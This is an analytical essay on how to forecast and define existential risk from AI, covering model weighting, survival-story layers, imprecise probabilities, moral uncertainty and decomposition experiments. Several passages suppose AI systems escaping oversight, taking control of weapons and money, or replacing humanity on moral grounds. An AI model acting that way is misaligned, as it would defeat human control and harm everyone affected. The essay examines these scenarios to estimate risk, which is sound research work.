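Very high and very low risk estimates both require great confidence in the argument behind them. Suppose someone puts the risk at 99% but would say 50% if their argument turned out to be unsound. They can allow at most a 2% chance that it is unsound, even if catastrophe is certain when the argument is sound. Similarly, if the sceptics who gave 0.12% would say 5% on learning that their reasoning had failed, they can allow at most a 2.4% chance that it will fail, even if catastrophe is impossible when the reasoning is sound. The upper estimate of the retraction rate for biomedical papers, 1 in 100, is not far below these limits, and arguments about the next 75 years of technology are presumably less reliable than most biomedical papers.

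### Finding weights for models

With more than two models, the forecaster needs a weight for each. The natural way to get one is from past predictions. If w_i is the credence in model i before seeing data D, then Bayes' rule gives the credence afterwards:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,P(D \mid m_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(D \mid m_j)}$$

This works well for weather but badly for an AI takeover. If one weather model gives each day's actual weather 1.2 times the probability that another does, then after 20 days the evidence favours it by 38 to 1. The invented forecaster from earlier has a credence of 0.4 in a "runaway" model of AI progress and 0.6 in a "gradual" one. Suppose the runaway model implies a 90% chance of reaching 2030 without AI taking control, and the gradual model 99.9%. If AI hasn't taken control by 2030, the forecaster's credence in the runaway model falls only from 0.4 to 0.375.

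Ord and colleagues suggest testing such models on smaller and more common disasters. This helps if a model predicts how often disasters of each size should happen, but two models with the same predictions for small disasters can differ on whether a large one is possible.

Model averaging combines the estimates from several models, using weights the forecaster has already chosen. This keeps the forecast from depending entirely on one model, but without a track record the weights are just opinions. Equal weights don't solve the problem, because the result then depends on how many versions of each view the forecaster lists. If the chance that AI takes control is 30% in the runaway model and 1% in the gradual one, equal weights give 15.5%. If the forecaster lists three versions of the gradual model, each also giving 1%, equal weights give 8.3%.

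Averaging models can also make events dependent even if they are independent in every model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. Suppose two safeguards fail independently in each of two models, with a 1/3 chance of failure for each safeguard in one model and 2/3 in the other. The chance that both fail is 1/9 or 4/9, which averages to 27.8%, but multiplying the average chances for each safeguard gives 25%. For one person who is unsure which model is right, 27.8% is correct, because one failure is evidence for the model with the higher failure chance. For a panel whose members all believe the failures are independent, the average implies a dependence that none of them accepts.

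A forecaster can also reserve some credence for the catch-all, the possibility that none of the listed models is adequate. To estimate roughly how much, the forecaster can check how often the truth in some field lay outside every model that experts were considering. That frequency doesn't give the chance of catastrophe if the catch-all is true. The catch-all also makes no predictions, so it has no P(D | m) to put into Bayes' rule. If the listed models all do badly, the forecaster should raise the catch-all's weight, but the rule doesn't determine by how much.

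Independent models can be compared with each other even when there are no outcomes to check them against. If three arguments for the same conclusion each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if half of each argument's chance of failure comes from one assumption that all three share, the chance that all three fail is about 5%. People who model AI risk read the same papers and often know one another, so the second case seems closer to the truth. Disagreement between their models is a good sign that at least one is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

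### Four ways to survive

Most models of AI catastrophe list what must happen for things to go badly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list the ways things could go well:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI doesn't destroy humanity because of the goals it has.
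- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as layers of protection and look ahead a few thousand years. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, where "destroyed" includes near-extinction and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The chance of destruction is therefore the product of the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have. They work it out for several imaginary forecasters:

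| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "for example at least 5%", and that anyone who thinks otherwise has to be very confident in some of the survival stories. Their numbers support this less well than they appear to, because raising each of the moderate optimist's four probabilities from 50% to 53% brings the risk below 5%.

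They also consider someone who gives each of the four stories between 5% and 25%, and report a range of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. (Five layers would give 24%.) This calculation error doesn't affect their conclusion.

The structure of the model matters much more than such slips. Cappelen and colleagues begin from a two-premise argument, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity. Suppose someone has no idea how likely any of this is and assigns 50% to each premise or layer. The two premises give a 25% chance of destruction, while the four layers give 6.25%, even though the person has learned nothing new.

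Estimates also depend on how a model treats time. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight can last, because small risks add up over thousands of years. If AI has a 0.1% chance of escaping oversight in any year, independently of other years, its chance of escaping within 1,000 years is 63%. A forecaster who treats escape over that period as a single event could easily say 50% without noticing that this requires an annual failure rate below 0.07%.

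### Dependent layers and missing stories

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) objects that the layers depend on one another. If AI becomes powerful, the best way to oversee it will probably be with other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. So if alignment has failed, much of oversight has failed too. He attributes half of oversight's 50% chance of success to methods that need aligned AI and half to methods that don't, so the chance falls to 25% once alignment has failed. The moderate optimist's risk then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. (He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) If a ban on research also counts as a crude form of oversight, only a third of the 50% is left and the risk is 10.4%.

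This affects the inputs, because a person who says "50%" for oversight may not have imagined a world where alignment has failed. As Grossi accepts, it doesn't affect the formula, which already uses conditional probabilities. His own figures aren't quite consistent. He assumes that aligned AI always makes oversight succeed. If alignment has a 50% chance, so does successful oversight by aligned AI. That accounts for the whole 50%, so other methods would add nothing and the risk would be 12.5%. The direction of his correction still seems right, and Touzet and colleagues likewise find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

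He also argues that trying to build one layer can weaken another. After several nuclear accidents, countries cut research on reactors, and he thinks this may have left the world with older, less safe designs. A failed attempt to ban AI research could likewise leave people with a powerful AI and outdated methods for controlling it. The model has one number for oversight when there is no ban. To use the model well, a forecaster would have to average over worlds where nobody tried to ban the research and worlds where people tried and failed.

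Grossi's deeper objection uses economists' distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't. There may be survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding a catch-all story with a 50% chance halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%. But if the catch-all contains four stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 0.4%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or a range, and that the same is probably true of the risk as a whole.

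This goes too far, because we know whether overlooking a survival story raises or lowers the estimate. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, points out that it makes the estimated risk too high, while overlooking a path to destruction makes an estimate like Carlsmith's too low. He therefore treats the survival-story method as giving an upper bound on the risk and Carlsmith's method as giving a lower bound, and recommends using both. If a person's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates is wrong. Someone who agreed with both Carlsmith and the strong optimist would be in this position, with a lower bound of 5% and an upper bound of 0.01%.

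In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their estimate is an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Once you have listed illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason. People know why guests don't turn up because they have been to many parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive powerful AI, so the list of survival stories deserves less trust. The estimate is also an upper bound only if its inputs are right, and Grossi's point about dependence is a reason to think that some of them are too optimistic.

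### Belief and plausibility

If forecasters can't give the catch-all a sensible probability, perhaps they shouldn't have to express all their doubts as a single probability. Lohn suggests using two other measures, which come from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the die with one starred face, two blank faces and three unseen ones, the belief that it will land on a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6.

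If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the accusation supports 80% belief in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because an accusation from an unreliable witness is no evidence either way. In probability, by contrast, an 80% chance of guilt implies a 20% chance of innocence.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). He writes the die as [C, N, I] = [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He converts these numbers to a probability with C / (C + N), which gives 1/3 for the die. An expert who says "25%" could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], where the risk is well understood, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where the expert knows almost nothing about it. A government might respond very differently to each.

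Two groups can assign the same belief to catastrophe and still arrive at probabilities that differ by a factor of 250. In Lohn's example, [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] converts to 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] converts to 25%. Such groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe, so they should spend their time discussing the evidence against it.

His conversion assumes that what we don't know resembles what we do know. If we instead split the unknown part equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the two groups get 25% and 50%, and most of their disagreement disappears. Getting a probability from the three numbers therefore requires a further judgement about the unknown part, the same judgement that P(X | not A) requires.

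Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% belief to catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, the result depends on how the 29% of cases in which they contradict each other are treated. Dempster's rule discards those cases and rescales the others, giving 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule counts them as ignorance, giving a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

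Lohn admits that the choice of rule is a serious shortcoming and that the rules can produce paradoxes. He claims that belief and plausibility communicate more than probability, not that they are more accurate. That is a fair reason to ask experts his two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against, but a weaker reason to replace the probability. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability.

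### Sets of probabilities

Another approach, called imprecise probability, represents uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. If you have watched a coin land heads about half the time in a hundred tosses, every function in the set gives heads a probability of about 50%. If you know nothing about how a coin is weighted, the probabilities they give range from 0% to 100%.

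The forecaster gives the argument a 60% chance of being sound and puts the risk at 5% if it is. If the risk when the argument is unsound, P(X | not A), can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall risk is between 3% and 43%.

Complete ignorance of this kind leads to a problem called belief inertia. Evidence can't move a committee member who is at exactly 0% or 100%, so a set that covers the whole range still covers it after any amount of learning. A range from 1% to 99% can narrow, since evidence that favours a claim by 100 to 1 moves it to between 50% and 99.99%. Evidence that strong is rare for AI risk, so a wide range is likely to stay wide.

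Learning can also make a precise credence vague, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a friend writes a sentence you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50%. The coin lands with the sentence facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the sentence is true. Your credence in heads now spans the whole range from 0% to 100%, as it would if the denial had faced up. Defenders of vague credences reply that the result is evidence about how the coin landed, but you don't know whether it supports heads or tails.

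### What a decision needs

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would always have precise credences. Suppose someone is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown weighting. The first loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a £5 profit. For a person with any precise credence in heads, at least one of the bets is worth taking. But for a person whose credence in heads runs from 0 to 1, each bet is worth somewhere between −£10 and £15, so it seems permissible to refuse both and give up a guaranteed £5.

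According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some decision rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both bets, which Elga has acknowledged. Bradley and Steele reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. So the bets don't prove that imprecise credences are irrational. But Seamus Bradley, who defends imprecise credences in his thesis, finds that making decisions under such severe uncertainty is "inevitably difficult".

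Bayesians reply that people have to act anyway, and that acting requires a weighting. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost only if the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. The range from 3% to 43% doesn't settle whether to pay for it. With a 60% chance that the argument is sound, the risk is above 10% exactly when P(X | not A) is above 17.5%. Whether or not a government buys the safeguard, it is acting as if P(X | not A) were on one side of that figure. A rule such as "prepare for the worst case in the range" doesn't avoid this, because following it means acting as if the risk were 43%.

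A defender of imprecise probability can answer that an action doesn't always reveal a belief. If the government were exactly indifferent at 10%, a slight discount would lead it to buy the safeguard, but an undecided government might stay undecided even after a large one. This seems to describe more accurately how people think about AI risk, but the government still has to choose whether to buy the safeguard.

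The range is most useful when every value in it supports the same choice. If a safeguard is worth buying at a risk of 1%, it is worth buying anywhere between 3% and 43%, so nobody needs to settle P(X | not A) first. If the threshold is 10%, which falls inside the range, the choice depends on whether P(X | not A) is above 17.5%, and people at least have a specific question to debate.

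## Uncertainty about values, and whether it can be scored

Whether a safeguard is worth adopting also depends on values, which affect what counts as a catastrophe and how much risk is acceptable. Values could also affect what an AI system does, if some philosophers are right about ethics.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes his explanation that he doesn't mean only humans count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's similar 2002 definition covered extinction and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents this alongside his later version, which refers to the potential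 for "desirable future development". The added words make it explicit that someone has to judge what is desirable.

"Potential" is also hard to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. If humanity's potential is the best future it can still reach, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because that future is still possible. She concludes that a loss of potential is best understood as a large loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed a definition based on expected value.

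Defining an existential catastrophe by the expected value lost solves the problem of the dictatorship but creates a new problem for forecasters, because expected value depends on someone's beliefs. Carlsmith points out that if those beliefs are subjective, merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe. A definition based on the value actually lost avoids this, but then nobody can be sure that a catastrophe has happened until the future is over, since a dictatorship that looks permanent may still collapse.

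People with different values will also disagree about which events count as catastrophes. Extinction is enormously bad if the value of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is less clearly that bad if what matters is how events affect particular people, or if preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. Some people think extinction would be good because of what humans do to other animals. Greaves argues that AI replacing humanity need not be a catastrophe if the AI is intelligent and sentient, or if it goes on to create many other beings with good lives.

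Carlsmith gives a 95% probability to his last premise, that a permanent and unintended loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much. He accepts that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but wants people to choose it knowingly.

That 95% could hide very different views. Imagine a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 that people must govern themselves, so that losing power is a catastrophe whatever happens next. The forecaster's other 0.4 is on the view that only welfare matters, whoever has it. On the welfare view, the takeover is a catastrophe unless the AI systems have good lives, and the forecaster thinks there is a 12.5% chance that they will. The probability of a catastrophe, given the takeover, is

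$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.875 = 0.95$$

Someone who is certain that the AI systems would have good lives, but gives the welfare view a credence of only 0.05, also gets 95%. If researchers proved that the systems would have good lives, the forecaster with the 0.6 would drop to 60% while the other person would stay at 95%, so the premise is partly about facts.

### How much risk to accept

Values also matter when someone decides what to do about a risk. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict p(doom). They ask how much risk a benevolent planner, choosing for all of humanity, should accept in return for faster economic growth. In one version, an AI takeover either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year and gets this much utility from consumption C:

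$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\theta} - 1}{1 - \theta}$$

Here θ is risk aversion (when θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C). The higher θ is, the less extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(These figures come from the paper's table. Its text misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%.) Three planners, one with each attitude, could agree that the chance of extinction is 5%, but only the one with a θ of 1 would go ahead.

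The acceptable risk falls so steeply because utility has a ceiling when θ is above 1. The table implies that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth no more than death. A planner with a θ of 1.5 already has 99.5% of the utility that unlimited wealth could bring, and so has almost nothing to gain from the gamble. If today's consumption were only 100 times that level, the acceptable risk would be 6.2% instead of 0.28%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much better than death we take present life to be, which is another value judgement.

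Value judgments about an outcome should not affect the credence assigned to it. If someone raises their p(doom) from 5% to 10% because extinction would be terrible, and then takes that into account again when choosing a policy, they have counted its badness twice.

### When ethics affects what happens

Many people worry that a highly intelligent AI could have any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and could destroy humanity while pursuing it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a system intelligent enough to do this could also reason about ethics, and might see that it should stop.

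Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system would judge any new goal by its present one, and that switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips. Ethics could stop the system only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them made the agent act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but thinks it deserves a probability above zero, and concludes that it makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely, so his forecast depends partly on a thesis in moral philosophy.

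But whether it lowers the risk depends on what the moral truths are. Häggström discusses the possibility that only pleasure matters. The AI would then have a strong moral reason to turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement for this, so the AI would kill us.

Suppose a forecaster gives the Tall Order a credence of 0.1 and puts the risk of extinction at 10% if it is false. If objective morality would certainly protect humanity, the overall risk is 9%. If there is a 20% chance that it would require our replacement, the risk is

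$$0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 11\%$$

The Tall Order therefore reduces the risk of extinction only if the chance that morality requires our replacement is below 10%. If replacing us really would be best, it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe in the sense of a loss of value. The forecaster should then give 11% for extinction but only 9% for existential catastrophe.

Unlike most claims in ethics, this one has observable consequences. If it is true, sufficiently intelligent systems should end up behaving similarly, whatever goals they started with. A system that understood ethics very well and still behaved badly would be some evidence against it, though a defender could always reply that the system wasn't intelligent enough.

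Moral views can also affect events without being true, if developers build them into AI. Growiec and Prettner note that an AI that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. One that maximised average welfare might keep the population small, by birth control or even by killing people. A forecaster predicting what such systems will do has to ask which moral theory their developers will choose, which is a factual question.

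### Setting credences in value views

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord treat doubt about ethics much like doubt about facts. Their example is Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. They suggest that someone in her position should have a credence in each moral theory she takes seriously.

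They don't say what those credences should be, but give three reasons to avoid extreme ones. Ethics is difficult, and one mistake can change the conclusion. Equally thoughtful people disagree about it. People are also overconfident about most things, and when they say they are 98% certain, they are wrong about 30% of the time. These are reasons to ask whether 95% is too high for Carlsmith's last premise, but they don't provide a way to find a better number.

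To use these credences in a decision, MacAskill and colleagues define the choiceworthiness of an option as the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. When they can compare theories on one scale, they recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

$$EC(A) = \sum_i P(T_i)\,CW_i(A)$$

P(T_i) is the credence in theory i, and CW_i(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A if that theory is right.

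If someone follows whichever theory they find most likely, their choice can depend on how the theories are divided. Suppose they give 60% to utilitarianism and 40% to a rival theory, then learn that utilitarianism comes in two versions, which seem equally likely. The rival is now the most likely theory, with 40% against 30% for each version, even though they have learned nothing against utilitarianism. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem, because splitting a theory into versions that imply the same choices doesn't change the probability-weighted sum.

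It does require a common scale, which is often hard to find. MacAskill and colleagues compare a theory on which only human welfare counts with one on which each animal counts half as much as a human. It seems natural to assume that a human life is worth the same in both. If so, saving 100 humans is worth 100 in both theories, while saving 800 animals is worth 0 in the first and 400 in the second. Saving the animals is then better if the credence in the second theory is above 25%.

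Some philosophers prefer to give each theory the same range of values, so that a theory doesn't get more influence just because more is at stake under it. If a world with all 900 creatures is worth 100 in both theories, in the theory that includes animals the 100 humans are worth 20 and the 800 animals are worth 80. Saving the animals is then better than saving the humans only if the credence in that theory is above 62.5%. MacAskill and colleagues reject this method because it implies that people who start to care about animals must care less about humans.

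A credence in "existential catastrophe" doesn't need a common scale across value views. Each view either counts an outcome as a catastrophe or doesn't, and the forecaster adds up the credences in the views that do. This sum leaves out how bad the outcome would be, so a world that is slightly too bad to be acceptable on one view counts as much as a world of endless torture. The probability alone therefore isn't enough for a decision.

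### If there are no moral facts

Non-cognitivists think that moral statements express attitudes such as approval or disgust, rather than beliefs that could be true or false. If they are right, it is unclear what a person with a credence of 0.6 in a moral view is 60% confident of. MacAskill and colleagues treat this as a problem for non-cognitivism, because people are obviously unsure about moral questions and non-cognitivists have to explain how that is possible. One difficulty is that an attitude varies only in strength, while moral doubt involves both how wrong a person thinks something might be and how sure they are. A person can be certain that one act is slightly wrong and only half sure that another is a terrible crime.

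Other sceptics think that moral claims express beliefs, but that all of them are false because there are no moral facts. If a forecaster agreed with Carlsmith's estimates but put a 30% chance on there being no moral facts, taking that chance literally would mean lowering the last premise from 95% to 66.5% and the total from 5.1% to 3.6%. This is an odd result, because doubting that there are moral facts shouldn't make anyone less worried about AI taking over the world.

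The forecaster can avoid this by defining "catastrophe" as an outcome that is terrible by the standards they care about. People who doubt moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) can still argue about what those standards are. Häggström, who is highly sceptical of moral realism, says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day. On this reading, doubt about values is doubt about what one cares about, or would care about after thinking harder.

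### Whether these credences can be calibrated

There is no agreed way to check answers in ethics, which is part of the reason we can't directly use how often people are right to test for overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues give a different reason, that basic moral truths are necessarily true. This can't be the whole explanation, because it is also necessarily true that 17 × 24 is 408, and psychologists could easily test whether people are calibrated about arithmetic by asking many of them and checking the answers.

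Without an agreed definition of existential catastrophe, a forecast's Brier score depends on who does the scoring. Suppose AI permanently takes power in 2060, and someone scores Carlsmith's 5.1% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. The squared error is 0.90 if the judge thinks the takeover was a catastrophe and 0.003 if the judge thinks it was the start of something better, even if both judges agree on every fact. A forecaster who wanted a good score would have to predict the judge's values.

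Some weaker checks remain, such as coherence. A person's credences in rival value views should add up to 1 if the views cover every possibility, and shouldn't change when someone rewords the question. This check catches mistakes, but a fanatic who is 100% certain of one view can easily pass it.

Another check is stability. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using a change of mind as a stand-in for being proved wrong. If someone is 99% confident in utilitarianism and a year later has become an egalitarian, they were probably overconfident. One can make this more precise, because consistent people who expect to learn something can't also expect it to move their credence in a particular direction. If q is the credence they will have later, then

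$$E[q] = p$$

where p is their credence now. Someone at 95% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to falling to 50% or below, since even if they reached 100% in every other case, the average would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 100% = 95%. If 100 people gave 95% to Carlsmith's last premise, and 30 of them had fallen to 50% or below after a few years of study, their original credences were probably too high.

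This test can mislead in both directions. People change their moral views because their friends do, which isn't evidence that their old views were wrong, and a dogmatist who never listens to anyone will look perfectly stable.

Researchers could run a useful test of people's credences about values by giving them the best arguments on both sides of a value question in random order. If people mostly end up agreeing with whichever argument they read last, their credences reflect the reading order more than anything about values. But passing this test wouldn't show that the credences were right, since people who share a prejudice can respond consistently to arguments and still be wrong.

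### Agreement after reflection

A forecaster could instead replace the value question with one that has an answer. Carlsmith suggests one such question while discussing definitions. It sounds odd to have a 50% credence that your own credence is above 90%, but it makes sense to have a 50% credence that it would be above 90% if you thought about the matter for six months. Other versions ask about other people:

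| Question about a possible future | How to settle it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Would the forecaster call it a catastrophe after six months' thought? | The forecaster spends six months on it | People may just find better arguments for what they already believed |
| Would most members of a panel call it a catastrophe after a month of discussion? | Someone convenes the panel | The answer depends on who is on the panel |
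| Would most people living in 2100 call it a catastrophe? | Someone asks them in 2100 | If AI is in power, it may have shaped their values |

The panel is the most practical of these because it doesn't require waiting for the future to happen. Researchers could write detailed descriptions of 50 possible futures, have forecasters predict how a panel would judge each one, then convene the panel and calculate the forecasters' Brier scores. If a forecaster gave a 90% chance that the panel would condemn each of ten futures, and it condemned only five, the forecaster was overconfident about the panel.

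However, the score measures how well people predict panels' verdicts. Eighteenth-century slave owners could have discussed slavery for a month and agreed that it was fine, and a forecaster who predicted this would have scored well. Someone who believes in moral facts should therefore treat a panel's verdict as evidence about those facts, and not very strong evidence if the members all have similar backgrounds. For a sceptic who thinks "catastrophe" means what they would condemn on reflection, the six-month question is the right one, though they may lack the patience to settle it.

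### Rewording the claim

A simpler remedy is to forecast only an observable event, as the 2026 expert survey did, and report the value judgement separately. Take the claim "AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070". Carlsmith notes that the overall chance of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than his separate premises. Asking about that removes the sixth premise. "Permanent" is still a problem, because nobody in 2070 could confirm it, so the forecaster needs an event that people could observe by then. For example:

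*By the end of 2070, AI systems will have controlled most of the world's weapons, electricity and money for at least five years, and no government will have been able to overrule them or shut them down.*

People with opposite values could look at the same evidence and agree on whether this had happened. They might still argue about borderline cases, so the question would need more detail, such as who decides and what counts as control. But Carlsmith warns that very precise wording can leave out some of the futures people are worried about. This question leaves out a takeover that kills everyone in six months, which would need its own question.

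The forecaster can then report each part of the estimate. These figures are invented, but chosen to reproduce Carlsmith's totals:

| Part of the estimate | Probability, given the earlier parts | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens by 2070 | 6% | 6% |
| The loss of control is permanent | 90% | 5.4% |
| It is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Only the 6% can be given a Brier score in 2070. The 90% is about facts, but nobody will know for certain in 2070 whether it was reasonable. The 95% should come with the value views behind it, such as the 0.6 for self-government and 0.4 for welfare in the earlier example, so that readers can substitute their own. Someone who cares only about welfare and agrees that the AI systems have a 12.5% chance of having good lives gets 4.7%, or 2.7% if they think that chance is 50%.

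Removing the value judgement barely changes Carlsmith's estimate, from 5.1% to 5.4%, but it matters more when people compare estimates. Two people could both give 5.4% for a permanent takeover but final estimates of 5.1% and 2.7%, because they disagree about how bad a takeover would be. From the final estimates alone, they would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is. They should discuss whether AI systems could have good lives, or how much it matters that people govern themselves, rather than whether AI will escape human control.

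Greaves sees no clear overall advantage for discussion in either a purely descriptive definition of catastrophe or one based on badness. With a descriptive definition, people with different values can agree on which events count but will disagree about how bad those events are. If they instead define a catastrophe by its badness, they agree that it is terrible but disagree about which events count. But the descriptive definition is clearly better for scoring forecasts, because it at least allows people to agree on what happened.

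The choice of event still depends on values. A permanent human dictatorship that used AI to stay in power would not count under the wording above, although many people would call it an existential catastrophe. Someone who worries mainly about suffering might instead ask how many animals or sentient AI systems will be living in misery. Forecasters can give separate probabilities for several events and let readers decide which to count as catastrophes. The probabilities of overlapping events can't simply be added.

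## Experiments on whether breaking a question down helps people

Since the 1970s, psychologists have used factual questions with known answers to test whether people do better when they break a question into parts. Judgements about values can't be tested this way because nobody can mark them right or wrong.

Some experiments on breaking questions down test how accurately people estimate a quantity, such as the amount of wheat the world grows in a year. Others test whether people's ranges for a quantity contain the true value as often as they expect. A few test the probabilities people give to events. Breaking a question down can improve one of these without improving the others, so a good result for quantities doesn't show that the same method would make a probability of AI catastrophe better calibrated.

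### Quantities

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The rest estimated the population, the average family size, the percentage of families that owned a camera, the percentage of those that owned a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used, and the percentage of the film that was colour. The experimenters then combined these answers. The people who wrote the breakdowns didn't know the true values.

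To measure the error, Armstrong and his colleagues divided the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the truth is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of 5. They ran the experiment on three groups of students, two of which answered all five questions:

| Question | True value | Median error, direct | Median error, broken down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 57 million | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
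| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 21.1, 10.2, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco grown | 1.8 billion | 103.2, 18.0, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831.3, 351.0 | 147.8, 184.7 |

The breakdown did worse in only one of the 13 comparisons, and only slightly. It helped most on the questions that people knew least about. Most students had a good idea of the number of families, so they gained little from breaking that question down. They gained a lot on the postcard question but were still off by a factor of more than 100. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the error in direct estimates on the tobacco question ranged from 9 to 103 between groups.

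MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that breaking a question down helps only when the answer is a very large number that people are unsure of. People have little feel for tens of millions, but they may be able to judge a percentage or an amount per family. They tested this with 280 people and ten questions:

| Question | True value | Average error, direct | Average error, broken down | Direct ÷ broken down |
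|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
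| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

They describe the result for the six large numbers as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy". But their 20 is the median of the differences between the two errors, such as 33.88 − 1.70 for the area of the US. The median of the ratios in the last column is about 3 or 4, which is a better measure of how much a typical estimate improved. Their figure for the four small numbers, a 458% increase in error, has the same problem. The error on those questions typically became about one and a half times as large.

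The entry for car accidents also looks wrong. According to the paper's quartiles, a quarter of the broken-down estimates were at least 20 times too low and another quarter were at least 2.6 times too high, so the average error must be at least 2.7, not 1.86. Breaking the question down still produces a large gain with either figure.

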